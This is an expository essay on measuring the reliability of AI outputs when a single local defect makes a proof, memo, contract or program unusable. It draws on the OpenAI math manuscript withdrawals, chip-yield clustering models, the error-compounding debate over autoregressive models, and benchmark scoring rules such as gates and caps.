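# Measuring AI reliability when one local defect makes the whole output unusable

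## How one defect can ruin a good output

People who evaluate AI systems often break an output into parts, mark each part, and average the marks. The average is a fair summary when a reader can keep the good parts and ignore the bad ones, as with a list of suggested book titles. But people use a contract, a computer program or a mathematical proof as a whole, so one bad part can make it useless while barely lowering the average. To measure reliability for such outputs, an evaluator has to find the share that someone could use as delivered, which can be far lower than the average mark.

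On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. The next day the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. One of the three concerned Weil classes, a difficult topic in algebraic geometry where human mathematicians have also made errors. Terasoma (2002), in *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles*, announced a result in the same area and withdrew it ten days later because of "a fatal mistake" in the proof.

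One wrong sign can invalidate a whole proof, because each statement in a proof follows from the ones before it. Suppose an author wants to show that some quantity is never negative, and on page 12 expands it into *a*² + *b*². A sum of two squares is never negative, so the result follows, and the author spends thirty more pages drawing consequences from it. But if the correct expansion is *a*² − *b*², which is negative whenever *b*² is larger than *a*², those thirty pages depend on an unproven claim, even if they contain no further mistake. The theorem may still be true, but the manuscript gives no reason to believe it until someone supplies a valid step.

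Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, describes a published proof that rests partly on a certificate, a set of computer calculations meant to establish the bounds that the argument needs. Zheng found 11 defects that affect the proof, along with some typographical errors. The defects do not refute the theorem, and the reasoning that reduces the theorem to the calculations still holds, but the certificate does not prove what the paper needs from it.

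### Artifacts, units and fatal defects

An *artifact* is something that one party delivers and another uses as a whole, such as a code change, a document, an image, or the finished run of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions). A *unit* is a part of an artifact that an evaluator scores separately, such as a line, a claim, a spreadsheet cell, an image region, an action, or a token (the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step). A *unit-level score* is a measure of quality averaged over units, such as the percentage of correct claims.

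A *fatal defect* is a local defect that makes the whole output unfit for its intended use until someone fixes it. The *usable rate* is the share of outputs delivered without a fatal defect.

The words "as delivered" affect how to count the OpenAI case. Besides withdrawing three manuscripts, OpenAI revised 14 others, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The revisions included patches to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call such repairs normal in frontier mathematics, and they probably are. But a manuscript with a gap in its main proof was unfit for use on October 6 even if OpenAI filled the gap on October 7, so it counts against the usable rate, while a manuscript with only an outdated citation does not. One day's withdrawals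 and revisions also can't establish how many defects the collection contains. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes a caution from OpenAI's repository that some results without a computer-checked version "could have issues."

Suppose a buyer thinking of acquiring a small software company asks an AI system for a due-diligence memo. The memo makes 40 claims about the company's customers, contracts, debts, lawsuits and finances, and 39 of them are right. The other gives last year's operating profit as $12 million instead of $10 million, because the system counted a one-off $2 million insurance payment as ordinary income. The buyer values companies of this type at eight times operating profit, and so pays $96 million instead of $80 million.

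A grader who marks the memo claim by claim gives it 39 out of 40, or 97.5 percent, even though the wrong profit figure led the buyer to overpay by $16 million. The grader could instead treat the profit figure as a gate, a requirement whose failure sets the whole score to zero, but must first decide which claims the price depends on. Each extra claim is another place where a fatal defect can occur, so a set of outputs can have a high average score per claim even when few of the outputs are usable.

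### How defects differ

It helps to consider separately how severe a defect is, how visible it is, how easy it is to repair, and how far its effects spread, because a defect can be bad in one respect and mild in the others.

A defect's severity is the damage it does to the artifact's intended use. An error can be real without being fatal. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, the computer scientist Aaronson recalls an earlier post in which he admitted four substantive mathematical errors in published papers, none of which affected the papers' main messages. The size of a defect on the page is also a poor guide to its severity. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recounts a reviewer's objection to a lemma that arose from the loss of a single bar over a symbol. The manuscript used the bar to mark "failure" in a condition on the probability of failure. Software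 that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the condition into one about success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and one could even construct a counterexample to it, but the manuscript's formula was different and the reviewers withdrew the criticism.

Visibility is how readily a reader notices the defect. In the memo, the sentence containing "$12 million" reads as fluently as those around it, and nothing on the page reveals the defect. The buyer would have to check the accounts to see what the profit figure includes. A page of garbled text might be just as unfit for use, but the buyer would send it back before it did any harm. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, the mathematician said of earlier AI models that their flawed proofs often looked perfect on the surface, with errors that were "really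 subtle" until one spotted them and then "really stupid".

Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports an algebra project in which several independent AI reviews missed gaps in the arguments for two cases of the result. The author then asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to rewrite the paper in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The gaps came to light on the second day, and the model then repaired them. Whether a defect is found therefore depends partly on the defect and partly on the method of checking, since a gap that a reader misses in fluent prose can stop a proof checker.

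Repair effort is the work needed to make the artifact fit for use once someone knows where the defect is. Finding the defect is separate work, and often takes more effort. With the accounts in hand, the buyer's analyst could correct the memo's profit figure in minutes and then rework the price. Some severe defects are about that easy to repair. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated theorems from 50 papers in that journal into Lean, then used AI models to search the translations for mistakes. In seven of the papers, the search found that the original theorem was missing an assumption and was false as printed. Being false is about as severe a defect as a theorem can have, but most of the missing assumptions were trivial and can be supplied by adding a phrase.

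The sign error in the OpenAI manuscripts seems to be one of the harder defects to repair. Changing the sign takes one keystroke, but finding another argument that works with the correct sign may take months, if there is one. According to 金融界, a company spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper when it cannot fix it.

Spread is how far a defect's effects travel, inside the artifact or beyond it. *KAPPA* (2026) shows exactly how a flaw spread inside one document. KAPPA is a kit of AI agents that checks the proofs in statistics papers using Lean. One of its test papers had a flawed lemma (an intermediate result that later proofs draw on), whose proof used a condition that the lemma did not assume. KAPPA found the flaw and could therefore verify two theorems and another lemma only on the condition that the disputed part of the flawed lemma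 held. A neighbouring lemma that did not depend on the flawed one passed without conditions. After the test paper's published correction, all three lemmas passed without conditions.

A defect can also have effects outside the work that contains it. In late 2024, media outlets around the world warned that black plastic kitchen utensils contained worrying levels of flame retardants linked to cancer. USAf's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) reports that a mathematical error in the underlying study had made one key chemical appear to exceed the safe limit, when the true figure was ten times lower than the limit. Researchers soon showed that an AI model could have caught the mistake in seconds, but the warning had already spread, and a correction to the paper does not reach everyone who threw out their utensils.

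The OpenAI collection is vulnerable in the same way, because some of its manuscripts build on others. Leech and colleagues note that its solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. A fatal defect in either result would leave that solution unsupported, however carefully the model had written it. In the memo, an error in the profit figure would affect the valuation and probably the size of any loan, whereas a wrong count of the company's parking spaces would affect no other figure.

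### Fatal for which use

Whether a defect is fatal depends on the artifact's intended use, so the same mistake can be fatal in one setting and harmless in another. Suppose an AI system dates a breach of contract to March 2021, when it happened in March 2020. In notes for a brainstorm about managing suppliers better, nobody needs the year. In a court filing, the year may decide the case, because the deadline for suing often runs from the date of the breach. The wrong date could make an expired claim look valid, and a client could pay for a lawsuit filed too late to win.

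The missing assumptions in the *Annals* papers probably worked in much the same way. A specialist could still use the printed theorem, and may well have supplied the trivial assumption without noticing it was missing. A proof checker can't fill in the assumption, and without it the theorem is false and has no valid formal proof.

A usable rate therefore means little until the evaluator specifies the use. If the buyer wanted the 40-claim memo only to decide whether to arrange a first meeting, a profit of $12 million instead of $10 million might not change the decision, and the memo would count as usable. Two evaluators with different uses in mind could agree on every error in the same hundred memos and still correctly report different usable rates. In practice, uses also change after delivery. If someone pastes a line from the brainstorm notes into a draft that becomes the filing, a previously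 unimportant date in that line can start to matter.

### Other failures with the same score

A single fatal defect is only one way an output can fall short, and a unit-level score may not distinguish it from the others. Two more versions of the memo, for example, could also score 97.5 percent.

In one memo, all 40 claims are slightly off, with flaws such as a rounded figure, a vague phrase or a customer count from the previous quarter. The grader deducts a fortieth of a mark for each claim. The memo puts profit at "about $10 million", and a buyer who relies on it will be mildly annoyed but pay roughly the right price. Enough small flaws could still make a document unfit for use, but then someone has to edit the whole document because no single repair would fix it.

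The other takes the wrong approach by describing the parent company when the company for sale is a subsidiary. Its claims about the parent are all accurate except for one misstated office address, so a grader who checks them against the parent's filings has no reason to deduct more than one mark. But the buyer cannot use the output, and correcting the address or any other single claim would not change that.

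The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ, and AI systems can apply the wrong one. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write Lean proofs, examines self-correction, in which a model sees the error message from its last attempt and tries again. The paper reports that this fixes mechanical slips but ties the model to the outline of its original proof, so each revision inherits any false logical step in that outline. In its example, a 1966 competition problem about the sequence of whole numbers that are not perfect squares, self-correction kept returning to the same incorrect chain of lemmas, while fresh attempts with the same computing budget produced a valid proof. The researchers chose this theorem to illustrate the failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

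You can't always tell whether an error is a local defect or a sign of a wrong approach just by looking at it. For example, the author who wrote *a*² + *b*² instead of *a*² − *b*² can fix the proof by adding one sentence if something elsewhere in the paper guarantees that *a* is at least as large as *b*. Otherwise, the whole strategy is wrong from page 12 onward, and the author discovers this only by attempting the repair.

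## From defect rates to the share of usable outputs

The due-diligence memo made 40 claims, and one wrong claim misled the buyer. Suppose an evaluator has checked many such memos and knows how often a claim contains a fatal defect. To estimate the share of memos a buyer could use as delivered, the evaluator can start by assuming that defects are independent, meaning that a defect in one claim doesn't change the chance of a defect in another.

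Let *p* be the probability that a unit contains a fatal defect. If units are independent, all *n* units in an output are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is very close to e^(−*np*), where e ≈ 2.718 and *np* is the average number of fatal defects per output.

If *p* is 1 percent, 66.9 percent of 40-unit outputs are usable, but only 13.4 percent of 200-unit outputs are. In both cases, 99 percent of the units are sound. Cutting *p* to 0.1 percent raises the usable share of 200-unit outputs to 81.9 percent.

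The evaluator can also start from a target usable rate *U* and solve for the highest tolerable defect rate *p*. For outputs of *n* units, *p* is 1 − *U*^(1/*n*), which is roughly (1 − *U*)/*n* when the target is high. For 95 percent of outputs to be usable, at most one unit in 780 can have a fatal defect if outputs have 40 units, and at most one in 3,900 if they have 200. The rate must be lower still for a spreadsheet with thousands of cells.

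Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same equation for task length. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

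Their experiment gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to add up the numbers for a given sequence of words. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432. If errors were independent, those results would imply one error in about 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 1,940 for Claude, or per-step accuracies of 99.99 and 99.95 percent.

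### When only some defects are fatal

Most evaluators count errors of every kind, so let *p* now be the rate of all errors and *s* the share of them that are fatal. The usable rate is then about e^(−*nps*). If 97.5 percent of a system's claims are correct, a 40-claim memo contains one error on average. If every error were fatal, 36.3 percent of the memos would be usable; if one in five were fatal, 81.8 percent would be.

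To estimate *s*, the evaluator has to measure the error rate on the critical claims separately, because those claims may be harder to get right. Working out an operating profit, for example, takes more judgment than copying an office address. Suppose 8 of the 40 claims determine the price, and the system gets 5 percent of those wrong and just under 2 percent of the others. Its average accuracy is still 97.5 percent, but only 66.3 percent of the memos are usable. Counting the price claims would put *s* at one-fifth, even though two-fifths of the errors are fatal.

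### When defects cluster

Suppose a hundred 40-claim memos contain a hundred fatal defects in total. If each memo has exactly one, none are usable. If the defects are concentrated in as few memos as possible, three memos contain them all and the other 97 are usable. If the defects occur independently, a little over a third of the memos would be usable. All three cases average one fatal defect per memo, so the average alone doesn't determine the usable rate.

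Chip manufacturers ran into this problem in the 1960s. They make many chips on one disc of silicon, called a wafer, and the *yield* is the share of chips that work. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, retraces the mathematics, starting with a chip that has no spare parts, so that any faulty component ruins it. If faults are independent, the yield is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of faults per chip. In 1964 Murphy found that this formula predicted yields that were far too low for large chips. The reason, which emerged later, was that faults cluster in some regions of the wafer and leave others clean.

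Murphy let the expected number of faults vary from chip to chip and averaged the yield over that variation, which raises the result. Suppose half of the companies for sale have simple accounts, and memos about them never contain a fatal defect, while memos about the other half average two. The overall average is still one defect per memo, but all of the first group are usable, along with 13.5 percent of the second. That makes 56.8 percent usable overall, instead of the 36.8 percent expected if defects were independent. The share is higher because more of the defects fall on memos that another defect has already ruined.

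Later researchers described the variation with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. This leads to the *negative binomial* yield model, in which the usable rate is (1 + *m*/*a*)^(−*a*). The clustering parameter *a* is smaller when defects cluster more strongly. Bogdanov and colleagues put its typical values for chips between about 0.3 and 7, and say clustering has effectively disappeared once *a* exceeds 4 or 5. The model gives these usable rates:

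| Mean fatal defects per output (*m*) | Independent | *a* = 5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 40.2% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 18.6% | 33.3% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 16.7% | 30.2% |

Clustering makes little difference when fatal defects are rare. The share of outputs with at least one fatal defect can't exceed *m*, the mean number per output, so a mean of 0.2 guarantees that at least 80 percent of outputs are usable, whether or not defects cluster. At a mean of 5, strong clustering makes the usable rate more than 40 times what it would be if defects were independent. In a 1995 paper on circuit boards, Tegethoff and Chen report that predictions based on independent defects underestimated yield by as much as a factor of ten. The US chip industry's 1997 technology roadmap adopted the negative binomial model, which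 allows for clustering, according to Semiconductor Digest.

An evaluator can estimate *a* by counting the fatal defects in each output in a sample and computing *m*²/(*v* − *m*), where *m* is the mean of the counts and *v* is their variance. Independent defects produce a variance about equal to the mean. If memos average one fatal defect with a variance of three, *a* is 0.5. Borrowing a value of *a* from elsewhere is risky even within one industry. *Negative binomial yield model parameter extraction using wafer probe bin map data* (1998) found that many wafers had larger cluster parameters than the literature usually reported. Defects on those wafers were less clustered, so the usual values would have overestimated the yield for a given defect count.

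When defects cluster, the defects found in some outputs are also evidence about others that look clean. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* found, using data on 77,000 IBM microprocessors, that chips that passed their first test were more likely to fail early if they came from regions with many faulty neighbours. By analogy, a memo that has passed review probably deserves more suspicion if the rest of its batch did badly.

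Defects can cluster because some outputs are harder to produce than others, as with the simple and complicated accounts, or because one defect makes the next more likely. Bogdanov and colleagues illustrate the second cause with Pólya's urn, which contains black and white balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. If black balls stand for defects, drawing a few early on makes later defects more likely.

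Sinha and colleagues found contagion in language models. When they edited the record of a model's earlier answers to include more mistakes, its accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for very large models. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect. Contagion adds defects only to outputs that already have one, so it raises the average defect count without changing the share of clean outputs. An evaluator who uses that inflated average to estimate *p* in (1 − *p*)ⁿ will underestimate the usable rate.

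### The argument that long texts are doomed

The independence formula is also the basis of a well-known argument against *autoregressive* language models, which produce one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Most language models work this way. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumed that each token has some probability *p* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

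If *p*, the error rate per token, were 1 percent, half of all answers would have gone wrong after about 70 tokens, or a few sentences. At 0.1 percent, this would take about 700 tokens. Miranda (2026) gives these figures in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* and lists three premises behind them: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a text never recovers from an error. The argument also treats every error as fatal, because LeCun defines an error as a departure from the set of correct answers.

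LeCun has acknowledged that the independence of errors is a weak point, calling it "a very strong assumption" in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. His slides for a later talk at New York University (LeCun, 2025) add "assuming independence of errors" to the formula.

The argument doesn't depend on errors being independent, though. If *p*ₜ is the probability that token *t* ruins a text that was correct up to that point, the probability that the whole text is correct is exactly (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), however the errors depend on one another. If *p*ₜ never drops below some fixed positive number, this product shrinks at least exponentially as the text grows. Showing that errors are correlated is therefore not enough to refute the argument. A critic has to show that *p*ₜ falls as the text grows, or that it is small enough for texts of practical length to stay correct.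 At one fatal error per million tokens, for example, 98 percent of 20,000-token texts would be correct.

Clustering can make the risk of an error fall as an answer gets longer. If some prompts are much harder than others, answers to the hard ones tend to go wrong early, so the answers still correct after a thousand tokens are mostly those to easy prompts. When Fridman suggested that training data might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun defended his argument by replying that developers can train a model on perhaps 80 percent of the questions people ask, but that it can break down on the vast number of unusual prompts that remain. If so, *p* varies greatly between prompts, and more answers will be correct than (1 − *p*)ⁿ gives for the average *p*.

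### Most tokens are not critical

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides tokens into two groups. *Key* tokens, such as those that state facts, express logical relations or change the topic, depend on distant context or general knowledge, and models get them wrong comparatively often. Grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the other tokens, so errors there are rare and become rarer as context builds up. If a text of *n* tokens has *k* key tokens, and the error rates for the two groups are *p*_key and *p*_other, the probability that the text is correct is about (1 − *p*_key)^*k* × (1 − *p*_other)^(*n*−*k*). The paper cites a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text are key tokens.

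Suppose 9 percent of a text's tokens are key tokens, and a model gets 1 percent of those wrong and never errs on the others. A 1,000-token text then has 90 key tokens and is correct 40.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.004 percent if the model had a 1 percent error rate on every token. At 10,000 tokens there are 900 key tokens, and only about 0.01 percent of texts are correct. Confining errors to key tokens makes the share of correct texts fall about eleven times more slowly as length grows, but the decline is still exponential.

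Arbuzov and colleagues therefore also need the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text. If the number grows with the logarithm of the length, the share of correct texts falls only as a power of the length. If the number stops growing at 50, for example, 60.5 percent of texts are correct however long they get. They present slow growth as a hypothesis based on a synthesis of other research, and acknowledge that they have not fitted their curves to data from any benchmark.

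The hypothesis seems plausible for a report that repeats itself or elaborates on a few decisions. It seems less plausible for a contract or a proof, where extra pages usually add clauses or steps that can fail. A key token in this sense also need not be one where an error would be fatal. For example, a model might have to look back many pages to get a minor supplier's name right, but the buyer might not care if the name were wrong.

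Arbuzov and colleagues also cite majority voting, in which a model solves a problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Such a gain is possible even if errors within each attempt compound uniformly, as LeCun supposed, although Arbuzov and colleagues argue that it is not. If each attempt is correct 40 percent of the time and the wrong attempts scatter over many different answers, the correct answer will usually win the vote.

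### How accuracy falls with length

More direct evidence comes from experiments that lengthen a task and record how often the whole answer is correct. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) used about 200,000 prompts to test three models on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. Accuracy typically stayed near 100 percent up to a certain length and then dropped. The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ did not fit this pattern well.

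Raju and Netrapalli propose that small inaccuracies build up in a model's attention, which determines how much weight each earlier token gets, and that the model produces a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the model could plausibly err. When *q* is 2, accuracy on a task of length *c* is 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). With *r* set at 0.0001 for illustration, accuracy is 98.2 percent at length 50, 63.2 percent at length 100 and 22.1 percent at length 200. An independent-error formula that agrees at length 100 would underestimate accuracy at length 50, giving 79.5 percent, and overestimate it at length 200, giving 40.0 percent. Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted most of their data closely but failed completely in one case.

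Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar sudden drop in accuracy in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They tested five models on shifting letters along the alphabet, adding integers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, without letting the models run code. The data ruled out independent errors at a constant rate for all 19 combinations of model and task that they analysed. Accuracy collapsed at lengths between 7 and 344 steps, faster than the exponential decline that such errors would produce. Several curves fit the collapse about equally well, and Hou and colleagues do not settle what caused it.

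They also found that wrong answers to the ten separate problems in each prompt tended to cluster in the same replies. In the quantum task, accuracy varied between replies about five times as much as it would if errors were independent. If a user needs all ten answers and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, independent errors would leave 34.9 percent of replies usable. This much clustering would leave about 72 percent usable, according to Bogdanov and colleagues' version of the yield model for a fixed number of units. So clustering can leave many batches of short problems fully correct, even though a rising error rate ruins nearly all long ones.

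Both experiments used models from 2025 on tasks that a short program can do perfectly, so the lengths can't be taken as limits on reports or software. But the results count against the idea that relaxing LeCun's premises always helps the models, because long outputs on these tasks did worse than a constant error rate fitted to shorter ones would predict.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect tasks to differ. The accumulated error has an upper bound when each part of an output depends only on nearby parts, and a lower bound when dependencies run across the whole output. Majumdar treats code as an example of short-range dependence, but that description fits a single function better than a large program whose files rely on one another. In Majumdar's theory, a perfect checker that intervened occasionally could limit the accumulated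 error.

### Self-correction

Models can also fix some of their own errors before delivery, and those errors don't reduce the share of usable outputs. Miranda suggests replacing LeCun's formula with a two-state model in which a text is either on track or off track and can move both ways. If an on-track text has a 1 percent chance of going off track at each step, and an off-track text has a 10 percent chance of returning, the share of texts on track settles at about 91 percent, however long the texts get. Without recovery, only 13.4 percent would still be on track after 200 steps.

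*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models recover from planted errors. One model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem, another model changed a detail in them, such as 1.5 to 15, and the first model then had to finish the solution. The paper reports that models can recover from such errors within a single response.

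How often models recover from an error varies by model and task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models reached the right answer after at least one detected failure in their reasoning. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, models trained to reason at length did so two to three times as often as ordinary models. But they recovered only 23 percent of the time on one set of visual puzzles, and the ordinary models recovered more often on a logic test.

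Miranda's calculation also assumes that an off-track text is equally likely to recover at every step, which looks doubtful. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly checked what answer a model would give partway through its reasoning. When the model's recent answers had mostly differed from its current wrong one, a short continuation led to the correct answer in 31 percent of cases for a Qwen3 model and 28 percent for a DeepSeek model. When the model had given the same wrong answer at every recent check, the rates were 10 and 5 percent.

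If models never fix some share *u* of their errors, the share of usable outputs again decays exponentially, with *npu* as the exponent, as it did with the share of fatal defects. If the error rate is 1 percent per step and one error in ten is permanent, 81.9 percent of 200-step outputs are usable, but only 13.5 percent of 2,000-step outputs are. Self-correction therefore keeps a system reliable over longer outputs, but it removes the limit on length only if permanent errors become rarer as the output grows.

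Evidence from agents suggests that the permanent share of errors can be large. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that recovered from an error typically did so within two steps, although some took as many as 78. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, used a stricter standard. Even with a repair plan, agents corrected the original error in 11 percent of 1,437 runs and recovered completely in 5 percent. In AppWorld, one of the benchmark's three environments, 40 of the 84 runs that succeeded at the task left the original error in place. Those runs passed the task's own test, but the remaining errors could still make the output unusable for someone who needs something the test doesn't check.

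## Scoring rules that register a fatal defect

After marking the parts of an output, an evaluator has to combine the marks into one score. The rule for combining them determines how far a single fatal defect can pull the score down. Suppose a grader reads three due-diligence memos, each with ten sections, and gives every section a mark between 0 and 1:

- Memo A has nine perfect sections, but its profit figure is wrong, so the profit section gets 0.
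- Memo B has small flaws throughout, and every section gets 0.9.
- Memo C has nine perfect sections and a half-right profit section, which gets 0.5.

Seven common rules give these scores:

| Rule | A: one section at 0 | B: all sections at 0.9 | C: one section at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Product | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
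| Gate on profit | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Cap of 0.6 on profit | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Negative points for profit | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The gate, the cap and the negative points all start from the arithmetic mean and change it only if the profit section scores below 0.8. In that case, the gate sets the score to zero, the cap limits it to 0.6, and the negative points subtract 0.5.

The *arithmetic mean* is the sum of the marks divided by the number of sections. A gain in one section makes up for an equal loss in any other, so A and B tie even though the buyer could use only B. If the profit section has extra weight, it takes larger gains elsewhere to offset a loss there, but they can still offset it. If profit counts for half the total, A scores 0.5, the same as a memo that is half right in every section.

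The *product* multiplies the marks. This makes most sense when each mark is the probability that a section is sound and the sections are independent, because the product is then the probability that the whole memo is sound. Doubling one mark offsets halving another, but a single zero makes the whole score zero. The product also falls as outputs get longer. Ten sections at 0.9 give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. That is reasonable if 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance of a fatal defect, but much too harsh if it means slightly clumsy wording.

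The *geometric mean* of ten marks is the tenth root of their product. It removes the penalty for length, but ranks memos with the same number of sections exactly as the product does. It is also very sensitive to small changes near zero. If a grader gives A's profit section 0.01 instead of 0, perhaps for tidy formatting, the memo's score rises from 0 to 0.63.

The *minimum* is a memo's lowest mark, so high marks elsewhere cannot offset it. It is the only one of the four rules that ranks B above C. But it also gives C the same score as a memo with ten half-right sections, which would take far more work to fix.

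If graders can only give each part 0 or 1, the product, the geometric mean and the minimum are all 1 if every part passes and 0 otherwise. This treats every part as critical, so the memo would score 0 for a wrong count of parking spaces, just as it would for a wrong profit figure.

Gates, caps and negative points let the evaluator single out the parts that matter. Using a *gate* assumes that nothing can make up for failing the requirement, though a high score on one of the remaining parts can still offset a low score on another. The result depends heavily on where the evaluator puts the gate and the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.4, C would score 0.95 instead of 0, and with the gate on a different section, A would score 0.9 again.

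A *cap* limits the score of a defective output but still gives some credit for the rest of the work. *PRISM* (2026), a method for choosing among a model's solutions to a problem, uses a cap when scoring reasoning. A solution scores below 0.3 if a checking model marks its final answer wrong, however good the steps look, and at least 0.5 if the checking model marks it right. The quality of the steps can therefore change the ranking only among solutions whose answers received the same mark.

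*Negative points* lower the score for each error, as in some systems for grading translations, but enough good work elsewhere can offset the loss. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) grades research answers on 3,934 criteria, 415 of which have negative weights. A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the maximum total counts only the positive criteria. In the paper's example, two positive criteria with weights of 10 and 5 get scores of 4 and 2, which earns 50 units out of a possible 60, or 83 percent. If the answer also fully committed an error with a weight of −10, it would lose 40 units and drop to 17 percent. But fully meeting one more positive criterion with a weight of 10 would raise it to 50 percent.

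### When one failure means zero

Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, applies gates to professional work such as acquisitions, contract negotiations and clinical pharmacy. The benchmark has 223 tasks, and each has 15 yes-or-no criteria: five mandatory, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". If *g* and *i* are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that an output meets, its score is

- 0 if it fails any mandatory criterion
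- 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i* otherwise.

An output that meets four of the five mandatory criteria and three of the five in each of the other groups scores 0. If the mandatory group also allowed partial credit, that output would score 0.68, compared with 0.40 for an output that meets every mandatory criterion and nothing else.

The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the gate on 27.9 percent of tasks, or 61 of the 219 on which it received a score. On the 158 tasks where it scored zero, it still met about 60 percent of the good-to-have criteria, which would have counted as partial success without the gate. Mid-ranking models met 40 to 50 percent of these criteria on their own zero-scoring tasks.

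But most of these failures affect the whole output rather than one part of otherwise good work. In one task, a manager asks for a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer who drives colleagues away, has sued a former employer, and is the only person who understands three critical systems. The plan may end up as evidence in court, so it needs goals that the engineer can meet alone and a third party can verify. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan, with subjective goals that depended on colleagues' cooperation, and scored zero.

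Maloo justifies the gate by arguing that a single goal based on colleagues' feedback would compromise the whole document, because the engineer's lawyer needs only one weak point. Such a goal would be a fatal defect in the sense used here, but the models made the broader mistake of treating a legal document as a coaching tool, which rewriting one goal wouldn't have fixed. The 72 percent of tasks that the best model failed therefore mostly reflect wrong approaches. Because a gate scores both kinds of failure as zero, that figure can't be used to estimate how often one local defect spoils good work.

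Maloo also argues that the gate isn't just noise, because outputs that pass it get similar average scores, between about 72 and 84 percent, whichever model wrote them. This is fairly weak evidence, since every passing output starts from 0.40, which leaves less room for differences, and a gate that failed outputs at random could also leave similar averages. The mandatory criteria are a stronger reason to take the gate seriously. Many describe concrete mistakes, and 74 percent of tasks have at least one that checks whether the output avoids a specific wrong answer. Still, the study has no human baseline and relies on a single AI judge. Its models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

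### Caps and the case for partial credit

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, combine all three approaches in a test of coding agents. Engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to real software, each with a solution and a grader. A typical grader has ten criteria, with weights that add up to 1. If *cᵢ* is the score on criterion *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight, a run scores

- 0 if it fails any gate
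- the smaller of Σ*wᵢcᵢ* and a fixed cap, such as 0.60, if it passes the gates but fails a "blocker"
- Σ*wᵢcᵢ* otherwise.

In this benchmark, failing a blocker caps the score, although some other benchmarks use "blocker" to mean a gate. Blockers cover properties essential to the change, while gates cover conditions such as leaving the project's existing tests untouched. A change that earns 0.85 on its criteria but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.60 scores 0.60.

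In October 2026, seven models attempted each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3 percent, but earned full credit on 26.6 percent of its runs. GPT-6 Astra averaged 63.7 percent and earned full credit on 23.4 percent of its runs.

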